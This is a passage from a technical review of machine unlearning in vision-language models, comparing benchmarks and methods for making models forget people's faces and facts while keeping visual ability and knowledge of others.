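The asymmetry may arise because the model recalls facts in earlier layers when given a name than when given a face, as Ko and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Text-only unlearning might mostly change the early layers, where the model has not yet identified the person from a face. Picture-based unlearning might change the later layers, which also process questions that use a name. Nobody has tested this explanation on UNLINK-VL, and the Qwen3-VL models may store facts in other layers.

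### Earlier signs of a mismatch

Liu and colleagues (2024) found on MLLMU-Bench that methods which ignore the difference between text and picture inputs forget inconsistently across the two. *UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this mismatch. It has 653 profiles, 500 of invented people and 153 of real ones, and links each piece of knowledge to both a text-only question and a picture question. The questions are multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and free-answer. Wang, Li and colleagues compared unlearning from text, from pictures and from a mixture, and found that text training worked best on text questions and picture training on picture questions.

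UNLINK-VL also shows the direction of the mismatch, using knowledge that researchers had not planted in the model. *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (2026), a benchmark for copyrighted characters and logos, shows a similar weakness with pictures. Gradient ascent did well on its text questions but much worse when a question involved a picture. The advantage of training on pictures may not extend to every kind of target, though. On safety data, *Words Before Pixels* (2026) reports more forgetting from text-only examples than from the same number of image examples.

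Picture-based unlearning can damage textual facts even when a method is designed to protect them. MMUnlearner largely spared LLaVA-1.5-7B's text answers on MLLMU-Bench. However, *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* reports that on UMU-Bench, MMUnlearner lowered accuracy on forgotten people by about 30 percentage points both with a picture (from 76.0 to 46.0 per cent) and in text (from 82.0 to 52.2 per cent). A method's apparent selectivity on one set of invented people may therefore not carry over to another.

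### Removing an association or removing a concept

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compare text and picture scores to judge what a method has removed. If the model fails picture questions about something but still answers text-only questions about it, they say the method has removed the link between its appearance and the stored knowledge. If both scores fall, they say the method has removed the concept.

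The GEMMU benchmark covers real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models already knew. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracy, in per cent, on images and wordings not used in training. SCRUB trains the model to move away from its original answers on the forget set and stay close to them on the retain set.

| Method | Forgotten, with a picture | Forgotten, text only | Retained, with a picture | Retained, text only |
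|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.82 | 86.32 | 86.69 | 85.25 |
| RMU | 2.48 | 83.91 | 84.34 | 85.28 |
| SCRUB | 3.07 | 41.22 | 84.11 | 87.04 |
| Gradient difference | 13.91 | 31.10 | 56.70 | 68.09 |
| Gradient ascent | 67.76 | 65.97 | 64.83 | 67.90 |

RMU is the clearest case of removing an association. It made the model fail almost every picture question about the forgotten concepts and left the text answers nearly intact. The same happened with fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model scored 1.66 per cent with a picture and 76.88 per cent without. Gradient difference lowered both scores, so Chew and colleagues class it as removing the whole concept, but it also badly damaged what the model should have kept.

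RMU's picture score of 2.48 per cent is suspiciously low. The multiple-choice questions that Chew and colleagues print have four options, so a model that merely failed to recognise the picture should get about 25 per cent right by guessing. The model is probably avoiding the right option or producing unusable answers when it sees one of these pictures. Although the surviving text score shows that the facts are still there, the picture score doesn't show that the model now treats the forgotten landmark as a building it has never seen.

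The two labels are also a poor guide to how much a method has removed. Chew and colleagues class SCRUB as removing associations and gradient ascent as removing whole concepts, although SCRUB removed far more of the textual knowledge. The label depends on how evenly the two scores fell, and gradient ascent lowered both by similar amounts. But it also lowered the retained scores by about as much, which looks more like general damage than targeted removal.

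### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In UNLINK-VL, unlearning from pictures also weakens answers to text questions. In GEMMU, RMU nearly eliminates correct answers to picture questions but does not affect answers to text questions. The results are compatible because the studies test different things.

Liu, Chen and colleagues train on one modality at a time and measure what happens in the other. Chew and colleagues put picture questions and text-only questions into the same forget set, so their scores can't show transfer, because the model was trained to forget both. The scores do show how each method performs when trained on both, and RMU in effect worked only on the picture questions. It is unclear why it failed on the text-only questions, and Chew and colleagues don't test an explanation.

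The methods differ too. UNLINK-VL doesn't include RMU, SCRUB or gradient difference, and it trains only on material about the targets, with no data for preserving other knowledge. The results are closer where the studies overlap. In GEMMU, NPO on Qwen3-VL-8B removed 56 per cent of the original picture score and 46 per cent of the text score, averaged over all question types.

How researchers measure forgetting also affects the results. UNLINK-VL trains on passages and tests with questions, so forgetting has to carry over to a new format. GEMMU trains and tests on the same kind of question, though the test uses new images and wordings. Chew and colleagues also chose each method's training settings using a score that weights text and picture questions equally, which favours settings that produce forgetting in both.

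Such choices can reverse the result for a single method. In PPU-Bench's complete setting, gradient difference on Qwen3-VL-8B removed the faces but left the text answers untouched. In GEMMU, the same method on the same model cut text accuracy from 86.32 to 31.10 per cent. "Removes associations" and "removes concepts" are therefore better read as describing a particular training run than the method itself.

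### Can a developer remove the face first and the facts second?

Wang and colleagues defend the narrow definition partly by arguing that a developer can always remove the facts in a second step. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* makes the same claim. Neither paper reports an experiment with the second step.

Unlearning can make a model worse at answering picture questions about a person without changing its accuracy on text questions, at least if the model has a separate vision encoder and projector to train. With the language model frozen, the null-space method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on UMU-Bench picture questions about the forgotten people from 76.0 to 44.2 per cent, while its text score stayed at 82.0.

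But 44.2 per cent is far from forgetting, and the second step is unlikely to complete it. UNLINK-VL shows that text-only unlearning leaves most picture questions answerable. After full NPO on text, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 86 per cent of its original accuracy on picture questions. If the same proportion held here, the second step would reduce 44.2 per cent only to about 38. This is a rough estimate, because the models and data differ. When the model recognises a face that the first step should have removed, it may still be able to reach facts that the second step blocked only when the user types the name.

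Pushing the first step harder also damages what the model should retain. In the null-space experiments, confining gradient ascent to the visual parts made the model worse at faces in general. Accuracy on MLLMU-Bench fell from 45.8 to 21.6 per cent for forgotten faces and from 45.2 to 22.8 per cent for retained faces.

In *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied something close to the second step on its own. They used text to unlearn material from the language model, reconnected it to the unchanged visual parts, and found that the model could often recover the target when it was given an image. Their remedy prepares the language model before unlearning. An inner loop applies a few steps of text-only unlearning, and an outer loop tests the reassembled model with pictures and adjusts the starting weights so that the same text-only steps work better next time.

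On a set of hateful memes, this left InternVL3-8B with 5.8 per cent accuracy on the forgotten material in text and 18.2 per cent with pictures. Applying NPO through the full vision-language model left 39.4 and 73.3 per cent. The targets were clusters of similar memes, and a meme's picture carries some of the evidence for the answer, so the model can answer correctly without using a stored fact about a person. The experiment still suggests that text-only updates can cause forgetting with pictures too, if the training beforehand includes pictures. A developer who applies an ordinary text method as a separate second step doesn't have the benefit of that training.

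*MLUBench* reports that damage builds up over successive requests to forget some of the benchmark's 127 entities. It also warns that continually unlearning from one modality could degrade the whole model.

On this evidence, the sequence is a poor default for removing both the face and the facts. It could work if the first step removed recognition almost completely, including for new photos, but the published methods don't achieve that. Training on text and picture questions together has more support. Wang, Li and colleagues found that it improved forgetting on both. Giving the two losses roughly equal weight made forgetting more stable and consistent, while extreme ratios made training unstable and forgetting worse.

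## What is forgotten when the question is about a picture?

Unlearning should change only what a model supplies from memory, but many methods also damage its ability to see. Take a photo of Ilka Brandner, the invented pharmacist from Graz, and three questions about it:

- **"What colour is her hair?"** The answer is visible. Anyone looking at the photo can give it.
- **"Which city does she live in?"** The answer is recalled. Nothing in the photo shows Graz, so it has to come from memory.
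- **"How old does she look?"** The answer is inferred. The model estimates her age from her face, as it would for a stranger.

Only the recalled answer clearly comes from stored information about Brandner. A reference model would still identify her hair as brown and might still estimate her age at about forty, but it would have no basis for connecting her to Graz.

Results in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Zeng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) come close to testing this. The researchers taught LLaVA-OneVision-7B the profiles of 1,000 invented people and graded its answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. On questions about visible details, such as whether someone is wearing earrings, the model scored 7.55 before it learned the profiles and 7.56 afterwards. On questions that came with a photo but required recalling the profile, its score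 rose from 1.46 to 7.48. Learning the profiles hardly changed how accurately the model answered questions about what the pictures showed, so forgetting them shouldn't change it either.

Inferred answers are harder to classify. A model learns to estimate age from a huge number of faces, so removing one woman's photos would make almost no difference to that ability. But if the model has lost Brandner's date of birth, it can partly replace that fact by guessing her age to within some years. Whether it needs the forgotten fact also depends on the wording of the question. It needs memory to answer "When was she born?" but not "How old does she look?", and it could answer "How old is she?" from memory or by estimating.

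Unlearning answers that are visible in a picture damages the model's vision, because the model works out Brandner's hair colour with the same vision encoder and projector it uses for every other picture, rather than retrieving it from a separate record. Training it to fail on her hair therefore makes it worse at recognising hair in general. Damage can occur even when the forget set contains only private facts. *SineProject* reports that unlearning often makes models reject harmless questions along with harmful ones, and traces the failure to the projector. During unlearning, the projector's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes, becomes badly conditioned. The model's representations of pictures then drift away from the words that used to match them.

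### Removing recognition with one image

*Single Image Unlearning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first method for removing recognition from a vision-language model. The method aims to stop the model from recognising a concept, such as Donald Trump, in pictures while keeping textual facts, such as that he has been president. Li and colleagues designed it to need only one training image per concept because someone who asks for removal may not have many pictures.

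To find out what a model says about a face it has never seen, they showed it 190 private photos that could not have been in its training data. It tended to answer vaguely or wrongly, with "man", "woman" or "John". They therefore train the model to give a wrong name, and build the training data around four targets:

- **Aligning with unseen concepts.** The model learns to call the man in the photo by an invented name, such as Jacob Campbell.
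- **Assigning a new visual description.** With the new name alone, the model linked the face to both names. Li and colleagues add an invented description of the concept's appearance to separate them.
- **Decoupling factual knowledge.** The first two targets alone made the model forget the facts about Trump as well, so the data include a true fact about him.
- **Preserving other knowledge.** Examples about unrelated concepts stop the forgetting from spreading.

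Training combines two losses. Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, makes the new text more likely. A second loss, the KL divergence, keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of the original model, which on its own would pull the model back towards saying "Donald Trump". Li and colleagues avoid this with two masks. Writing $p_0$ for the original model's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the current ones, the loss is

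$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta \sum_t s_t \sum_w u_w\, p_0(w)\log\frac{p_0(w)}{p_\theta(w)}.$$

The mask $s_t$ is 0 at positions where the training text contradicts the original model's knowledge, such as the words "Jacob Campbell". The mask $u_w$ is 0 for the words of the target's real name, wherever they appear. Each mask is 1 everywhere else. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and $\beta$ to 0.75, and train on a single concept for six steps.

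The MMUBench benchmark has 20 concepts with at least 50 images each, including people, cartoon characters such as Hello Kitty, and painting styles such as Van Gogh's. One image of each concept is for training and the rest are for testing. MMUBench also tests models with different wordings and measures the fluency and variety of their answers and their performance on eight general picture benchmarks.

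All four methods that Li and colleagues tried on LLaVA-7B scored 100 per cent for forgetting on the training image of Trump, but on unseen images Single Image Unlearning scored 99.0 per cent, refusal training 58.3 and gradient ascent 36.3. After gradient ascent, the model also averaged only 9.0 on the general benchmarks, compared with 60.7 after Single Image Unlearning. On the 13-billion-parameter model, Single Image Unlearning still scored 90.0 per cent on unseen images, while refusal training scored 10.7.

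Gradient ascent did better when the model had to forget all 20 concepts at once, scoring 100 per cent for forgetting, but only because the model answered everything with "image image image".

The general benchmarks detect a collapse like that one, but they have no questions closely related to the target. They don't test whether the model can still say what Trump is wearing in photos where it can no longer name him, or whether it still recognises people who look like him. Li and colleagues did notice that, after forgetting Trump, a model also misnamed his wife in a family photo, though it recognised her when they cropped him out.

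Later work changed the method and the tests. Huo and colleagues kept the goal but dropped the invented name. *SGPVT*, a newer paper from some of the original team (Li, Zhang and colleagues), found that forgetting spreads to concepts that look like the target and that the risk rises smoothly with visual similarity. An average over general benchmarks can miss this entirely.

### Deleting the answer to one question

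Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, criticize MMUBench for the same reason and choose a much smaller target. In their benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, the target is the answer $a$ to a question $q$ about an image $v$. For example, a model that identifies the street in a photo as Beverly Hills Drive should no longer do so after deletion. The 500 examples come from OK-VQA, an older set of picture questions that require outside knowledge. Patil and colleagues delete knowledge that LLaVA-1.5 already has.

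They measure direct success by how far the answer's probability falls:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}(a \mid q,v) - p_{\text{after}}(a \mid q,v)}{p_{\text{before}}(a \mid q,v)}.$$

If the probability drops from 0.80 to 0.04, the score is 0.95. But this score covers only the exact picture and question used for deletion, so each example comes with variations.

Suppose the photo shows a Dalmatian on a beach, the question is "What breed is this dog?", and the model has to lose the answer "Dalmatian". UnLOK-VQA would test three altered pictures for which that answer is still right. One is the same photo with noise added, and another has an irrelevant object, perhaps a frisbee, painted over. The hardest is a new picture that an image generator makes from a description of the original. UnLOK-VQA would also vary the question in three ways, by adding an irrelevant opening sentence,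 paraphrasing it, or putting a prompt designed to get round refusals before it. The model should no longer give the answer in any of these cases.

Other variations test what the model should retain. A neighbouring picture changes the right answer to the same question, for example by showing a poodle instead of the original dog. The easier version shows a poodle in any setting, and the harder one shows it in a scene like the original. A neighbouring question asks about another part of the original photo, such as what the dog is standing on. Software generated all the variations and people checked them. About three quarters of the rephrased items and two thirds of the neighbouring ones met the standard at first, and over 90 per cent did after manual filtering.

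These tests make the task broader than removing an answer about one picture. A model that can't say "Dalmatian" even for a newly generated picture can no longer name the breed by sight. Patil and colleagues want to delete sensitive information, but much of OK-VQA asks about common knowledge like this, which no one would need to remove. It stands in for facts such as a private address, though one kind of fact may be harder than the other to separate from related knowledge.

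Patil and colleagues compared six deletion objectives, using LoRA to edit one layer of the language model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy LLaVA-1.5-7B lost with four of them. Maximum entropy makes the model's next-word predictions as uncertain as possible at several layers. Head projection keeps the deleted answer out of the most likely words at those layers.

| Objective | Random questions | Other questions about the same picture | Same question about similar pictures |
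|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Refusal training | 4.5 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 2.9 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Head projection | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Gradient ascent damages the model's answers when the same question is asked about a similar picture, though it appears to do almost no harm on random questions. With maximum entropy, performance fell by 6.0 points on the easier neighbouring pictures and 18.0 on the harder ones. It fell much less on other questions about the original photo, so a small edit can remove one answer and still let the model answer questions about most of the photo's visible content. But each of these edits removes only one answer, and forgetting dozens of people at once is a much larger change.

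The model often gave deleted answers again when Patil and colleagues changed the question, the picture or both, though least often with head projection. Edits to the language model carried over to new pictures and wordings better than edits to the projector did. This fits evidence from LLaVA-1.5-7B that facts about people are stored largely in the language model's MLPs.

### Testing whether the model can still see

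UnLOK-VQA asks about visible content as one of several kinds of neighbour. Zeng and colleagues, who presented their work at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2026, make it a condition of success. In their benchmark, S-MLLMUn Bench, an unlearned model must do three things:

- give something other than the stored answer to questions about the people to forget;
- give the stored answer to questions about everyone else;
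- answer visible questions correctly for the photos of both groups.

The model must forget Brandner's address but still answer whether she is wearing earrings in her photo. Questions about stored facts are asked both with a photo and in text alone.

The first condition accepts any wrong answer, including nonsense, so Zeng and colleagues also grade whether answers are coherent. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes why this was necessary. After unlearning with an older method, a model just repeated one word when asked which city someone lived in, and gave the same word when asked about a person's hair colour. This model would do very well if judged only by how little private information it revealed.

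Their method, SMFA, starts with refusal training on the forget set, mixed with a few examples to keep. Call the resulting change to the weights $\Delta W_f$. On its own, it tends to make the model refuse too much. The researchers then start again from the original model and train it only on the few examples to keep, which gives a second change, $\Delta W_a$, the "retaining anchor". They cancel an entry of $\Delta W_f$ if it has the opposite sign to the same entry of $\Delta W_a$ and is also much larger:

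$$\Delta W_{a}\,\Delta W_{f} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad |\Delta W_{f}| > k\rho\,|\Delta W_{a}|, \qquad k = 5.$$

$\rho$ corrects for the overall sizes of the two changes, and is 1 if they are equally large. In that case, an entry of 0.06 in $\Delta W_f$ would be removed if the matching entry in $\Delta W_a$ were $-0.01$, because 0.06 is more than five times 0.01, while an entry of 0.03 would stay. The method then adds what is left of $\Delta W_f$ to the original weights.

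The table shows factual accuracy scores, from 0 to 10, for LLaVA-OneVision-7B when it has to forget 5 per cent of the people. Every question comes with a picture. Model Tailor undoes the parts of the earlier fine-tuning that seem to matter least for the examples the model should retain.

| Model | Forgotten people, visible | Forgotten people, recalled | Retained people, visible | Retained people, recalled |
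|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 7.55 | 1.46 | 7.74 | 1.45 |
| After learning the profiles | 7.56 | 7.48 | 7.62 | 7.69 |
| Model Tailor | 6.97 | 2.06 | 6.96 | 2.03 |
| MANU | 6.63 | 3.95 | 6.30 | 3.80 |
| Refusal training | 6.31 | 4.77 | 6.84 | 6.03 |
| SMFA | 7.02 | 4.73 | 7.33 | 6.56 |

On questions with photos, SMFA made the model forget no more than refusal training did, but it did less damage. Zeng and colleagues write that SMFA "effectively erases targeted knowledge", which is too strong, because the model still scored 4.73, well above the 1.46 of a model that had never learned the profiles. Model Tailor came much closer to that model's score on the people to be forgotten and preserved most of the model's visual ability, but it also made the model forget everyone else.

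The mask undoes some of the forgetting but preserves more of the answers about retained people. For the forgotten people, word overlap with the stored answers to picture questions fell from 0.676 to 0.312 without the mask, but only to 0.460 with it. For the retained people, overlap was 0.486 without the mask and 0.622 with it. The need for protection grows with the number of people the model must forget. When it had to forget 10 per cent of the people, refusal training lowered its grade on questions about what is visible in their pictures from 7.57 to 4.50, while SMFA kept it at 6.41.

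Each profile also has a medical picture of an eye. MANU and refusal training damaged the model's descriptions of these pictures much more than its descriptions of faces, a difference that is lost in averages over all pictures. The eye pictures also show how hard it can be to separate visible content from recalled content. In one woman's profile, the picture is a slide of choroidal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. Zeng and colleagues count describing the slide as visible content, which the model must keep even for someone it has forgotten. But the same description is part of her profile, and a diagnosis is highly private. When the model answers correctly, it may have read the slide or remembered the description.

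### Forgetting word by word

An answer can mix visible and recalled content. Asked to describe Brandner's photo, a model might reply, "Ilka Brandner, a pharmacist from Graz, is standing by a window in a red coat." Most methods would treat the whole sentence as something to forget. In *CUSE*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that only about 20 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) in such answers depend strongly on the target. They try to concentrate the forgetting on those tokens.

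To find them, they sample an answer from the model as it currently is. They then replace the person's face with that of someone else who has similar features, leaving the hair, clothes and background as they were, or replace the name in a text question. For each token $y_t$, they ask the original model how much less likely it has become:

$$\Delta_t = \log p_0(y_t \mid \text{real input}) - \log p_0(y_t \mid \text{altered input}).$$

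If the probability of "Brandner" falls from 0.80 to 0.01 when the face changes, $\Delta_t$ is about 4.4. "Red" should be as likely as before, so its $\Delta_t$ should be near zero. Ding and colleagues convert positive $\Delta_t$ values into a sensitivity $a_t$ between 0 and 1, give each token a weight of $1 + 2a_t$, and rescale the weights so that they average 1. In a ten-token answer with two fully sensitive tokens ($a_t = 1$) and eight with no sensitivity ($a_t = 0$), the two get a weight of 2.14 each and the other eight get 0.71 each.

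The other tokens still take part in forgetting, but the choice of teacher protects the description of the red coat. The model learns to match a frozen copy of the original model that is instructed not to reveal or confirm the target information. That copy can still describe the coat, so the training gives the model little reason to forget its colour. For the retain set, the teacher is a second frozen copy, instructed to answer fully and accurately.

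On MLLMU-Bench, CUSE lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 59.2 to 11.2 per cent on the forgotten people, but only from 60.7 to 60.5 per cent on the retained people. ASRU, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 30.4 per cent on the forgotten people and 50.6 per cent on the retained people. Like RMU's picture score on GEMMU, CUSE's 11.2 per cent is below chance, so the model is probably declining to answer, as the teacher's instructions encourage.

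Ding and colleagues also added questions about general visual attributes to the benchmark. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CUSE answered 64.9 per cent of these correctly, more than the other unlearning methods they compared. It is less clear how much the word-by-word weighting contributed to this. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the weighting mostly improved forgetting. Giving every token the same weight raised accuracy on forgotten people from 11.2 to 24.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy on retained people by less than a point, to 59.7 per cent.

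The approach also depends on the replacement face. If that face looks older or has different eyes, words about age or eye colour will seem to depend on Brandner's identity, and training will target them more strongly. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect replacements can distort the estimates.

### When the problem is inference

Some researchers aim to remove the answers a model infers from a picture. In *Safe-LLaVA*, Kim, Sirnam and colleagues (2025) want models to stop stating people's age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight. A model can describe a stranger as a young Asian man without remembering anyone, so deleting any one person's data would not stop it. The task has no target person and so no natural forget set. This is policy-defined removal, where success means that the model's answers obey a rule.

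Kim and colleagues don't use unlearning. They clean the training data of the LLaVA models and train again. They found more than 400,000 references to gender in it and 54,000 to age. GPT-4o rewrote the data under three rules:

- If the question asks for one of the five traits, the answer becomes a refusal.
- If only the answer mentions a trait, neutral wording replaces it, so "A young Asian man is reading a book" becomes "A person is reading a book."
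- If neither mentions a trait, nothing changes.

Their benchmark, PRISM, has 2,200 images and tests direct questions separately from open requests to describe a picture. According to *Safe-LLaVA*, GPT-4o refused every direct question, but about 64 per cent of its open descriptions mentioned at least one of the traits. Instructing a model not to reveal such information didn't help much. LLaVA-1.5-7B, given that instruction, refused between 2 and 8 per cent of direct questions, depending on how hard the question pressed for an answer and which model judged the replies.

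Kim and colleagues report that training on the cleaned data substantially reduced both kinds of disclosure. General ability stayed about the same, with a score of 86.1 against 86.6 on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't there. But that comparison leaves out images containing people, where a loss of visual ability would be most likely. More recently, *PrivMark* (2026) used about 9,000 pairs of original and cleaned answers from Safe-LLaVA to steer models away from such disclosures by altering the picture.

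The table returns to Brandner's photo and shows what each task asks of the three answers. For UnLOK-VQA, the answer to delete is "Graz".

| Task | Hair colour | Home city | Apparent age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Image Unlearning | Unchanged | Wrong or vague, because the model no longer recognises her | Unchanged |
| UnLOK-VQA | Unchanged | No longer "Graz", though her job should survive | Unchanged |
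| S-MLLMUn Bench | Unchanged | Anything coherent except "Graz" | Unchanged |
| CUSE | Unchanged | Withheld, even within an otherwise accurate description | Unchanged |
| Safe-LLaVA | Unchanged | Unchanged | Refused |

The four unlearning tasks have the same answers to these three questions, but Safe-LLaVA has the opposite answer to two of them. It would still let the model tell strangers where Brandner lives, because home city isn't one of its five traits.

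The tasks also conflict when the question is about the colour of her eyes instead of her hair. Eye colour is just as visible, so by the standard of S-MLLMUn Bench, a model that refuses to give it has lost some of its visual ability. PRISM counts the same refusal as a success, and counts even a hedged answer such as "possibly blue" as a failure.

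## How is one person forgotten when others share the picture or the record?

Suppose a photo from a pharmacy opening shows Ilka Brandner, the invented pharmacist from Graz, between her brother Jonas and her colleague Marta Weiss. A model can name all three, but only Ilka has asked the developer to make the model forget her. After unlearning, the model should still name Jonas and Marta, and describe Ilka as it would a stranger.

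The classical definition of unlearning removes whole items of training data, so it can't remove only Ilka from a photo she shares with Jonas and Marta. If the photo goes into the forget set, the reference model never trains on it and also loses what it would have learned from it about Jonas and Marta. If the photo stays in the retain set, the reference model still learns what Ilka looks like. The developer could blur her face and train the reference model on the altered photo, but that photo was never in the original data.

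Dividing the data into smaller units helps separate people who share a picture. Guang and colleagues define the forget set in PPU-Bench as triples of an image, a question and an answer. "Who is standing in the middle?" can then go in the forget set and "Who is standing on the left?" in the retain set, although both questions are about the same photo. But "Name everyone in this picture" has a single answer that contains all three names, and gradient ascent on that answer makes Jonas's and Marta's names less likely along with Ilka's.

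Some benchmarks avoid pictures of several people. Guang and colleagues filtered group photos out of their test images. Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026), in *SALMUBench*, discarded images that seemed to show more than one person.

### One face in a group

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AUVIC*, made group photos the main test. They first measured how unlearning one face by gradient ascent affects recognition of others. They made LLaVA-1.5 forget one concept at a time from a set of eight, with 30 images for each. When the target was Donald Trump, recognition of him fell from 93 to 3 per cent, but recognition of Joe Biden also fell to 11 per cent and of Boris Johnson to 23 per cent. Taylor Swift and Hello Kitty were largely unaffected.

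Unlearning one person can also damage a model's knowledge of someone who resembles the target or merely appears in the same picture, as happened with Trump's wife after Single Image Unlearning.

AUVIC, the method that Chen, Li and colleagues propose, trains two networks against each other. A small generator adds a faint pattern to a picture, changing no colour value by more than 8 out of 255, to make the model more likely to name the target. The vision-language model trains to suppress the name anyway. The objective is

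$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{f} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{p} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{c}\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the generator's weights and $\theta$ for the model's trainable weights, a small set added to its vision encoder. The forgetting loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ is high when the model gives the target's name a high score. The preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_p$ is high when the model gives low scores to the names of certain protected people, called anchors. The consistency loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ grows as the model's answers to the altered picture move away from its answers to the original. Because the generator keeps producing new patterns that bring the name back, the model can't succeed just by failing on a fixed set of photos.

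The choice of anchors is the weak point for group photos. The method starts with a list of public figures written by GPT and compares the language model's vectors for each name with those for the target's name. It adds some random noise and protects the closest matches. Neither a person's face nor their presence in the photo affects the choice. If Jonas and Marta were both on the list, the method would probably favour Jonas, who shares Ilka's surname, even if Marta looked more like her.

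The benchmark, VCUBench, has four kinds of photo: the target alone, other celebrities alone, groups that include the target, and groups that include none of the targets. Chen, Li and colleagues kept only pictures that the original LLaVA-1.5 identified correctly and wrote twenty questions for each, for a total of more than 15,000 examples. The table shows their results, in per cent, with Trump as the target.

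| Method | Trump not named, group photos | Trump not named, photos of him alone | Other people still named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 84.5 | 89.2 | 30.2 |
| Refusal training | 49.1 | 80.4 | 54.5 |
| Single Image Unlearning | 92.4 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| AUVIC | 93.6 | 97.9 | 83.2 |

All four methods hid Trump less reliably in group photos than in photos of him alone, and for refusal training the gap was 31 points. A test that used only portraits would have missed this. AUVIC did best both at hiding the target in group photos and at still naming the other people. Averaged over six targets, it hid the target in 97.0 per cent of group photos and named 75.3 per cent of the other people. The original model had named the people in these pictures correctly, so AUVIC no longer named about a quarter of the people it should have.

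Both the anchor sampling and the generator contribute to the method's results. With Trump as the target, removing the anchor sampling cut retention from 83.2 to 64.6 per cent, and removing the generator cut it to 60.4 per cent. With both removed, retention was 75.4 per cent, but the model hid Trump in only 27.4 per cent of group photos.

But the retention score doesn't answer the question about Jonas and Marta, because it counts any non-target person, and VCUBench includes celebrities photographed alone and groups without a target. A model could score well by naming those people and still fail to name whoever is standing next to Trump. The most direct evidence is one published example, a photo of Biden and Trump. After gradient ascent, the model described two unnamed men, one of them "likely a musician", whereas after AUVIC it answered "Joe Biden and a man with blonde hair."

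VCUBench would count an answer of just "Joe Biden" as successful forgetting, although it leaves out someone who is plainly in the picture. *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which the model should describe what is visible about a forgotten person without giving personal details. For the pharmacy photo, a good answer would be "Jonas Brandner, a woman in a red coat, and Marta Weiss."

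### Who needs protecting?

An edit could mistakenly harm at least three groups of people: those who resemble the target, those who appear beside the target, and everyone else. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PRMU*, test the first group more carefully than AUVIC does. For each of 1,080 public figures, they pick five neighbours by adding up five signals: the same occupation, the same nationality, a close birth year, similar fame, and a similar-looking photo.

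One paper used gradient ascent to make Qwen3-VL-8B forget 150 people at once, then measured the word overlap between the model's free-form answers to text questions and the correct answers. The score fell from 0.777 to 0.593 for the targets, from 0.752 to 0.585 for their neighbours, and from 0.763 to 0.600 for unrelated people. The paper concludes that neighbours suffer significantly more than unrelated people, but in this test the two groups lost almost the same amount and the targets lost only slightly more, which looks like general damage to the model.

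Their own method, SGPE, switches on an edit only when the input resembles the target. It was more selective on text questions than on photos. On text questions, it lowered the targets' score to 0.399 and the neighbours' to 0.578. On photos, it lowered the targets' score from 0.647 to 0.368 and the neighbours' from 0.596 to 0.346, so it barely distinguished the two groups. A group photo might be harder still, because if Ilka's presence switches the edit on, it stays on while the model names Jonas and Marta.

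When a request covers only some facts about a person, an edit can also damage what the model knows about the rest. Selvas-Sala and colleagues separate this from harm to other people. They work with CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and use invented people with private details. One test set covers people the unlearning method never sees. Another covers the facts that should remain after some of a person's details are removed, such as their job when the request named a phone number. Existing methods either forgot too little or erased more than the request covered. With a single score for everything retained, a developer couldn't tell which kind of harm had occurred.

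### A person and the scene around them

Even a photo of one person contains more than that person. *PEBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) says that "the underlying problem is often poorly defined" and criticizes earlier benchmarks for treating each target in isolation. It examines whether making a model forget a person also damages what it can say about the event in the same picture, and whether forgetting the event damages what it can say about the person.

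Researchers generated 200 fictional people and placed each of them in the same 40 scenes, such as a marathon, a museum visit or a business meeting. This produced 8,000 images, each showing one named person at one event. They trained LLaVA-7B on all the images, then removed either 20 people or 5 events. The forget set contained every image of the chosen people or events, with some held back for testing. The researchers also trained a reference model on the images outside the forget set.

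The score for forgetting a person is the percentage of images in which the model no longer gives the right name. For events, GPT-4 compares the model's description with the true description and the reference model's, then scores it from 0 (identical to the truth) to 1 (matching the reference model). PEBench adds a measure called scope. When the target is a person, scope is the word overlap between the model's description of the scene and the correct description. When the target is an event, scope is the percentage of people in images of the event whom the model still names.

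| Method | People removed: forgotten | People removed: others still named | People removed: scene described | Events removed: forgotten | Events removed: people still named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.0 | 97.5 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 100.0 |
| Refusal training | 100.0 | 4.1 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 98.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 3.9 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 78.5 |
| Gradient difference | 98.9 | 21.5 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 81.5 |
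| Single Image Unlearning | 100.0 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 84.5 |
| Reference model | 100.0 | 96.4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 100.0 |

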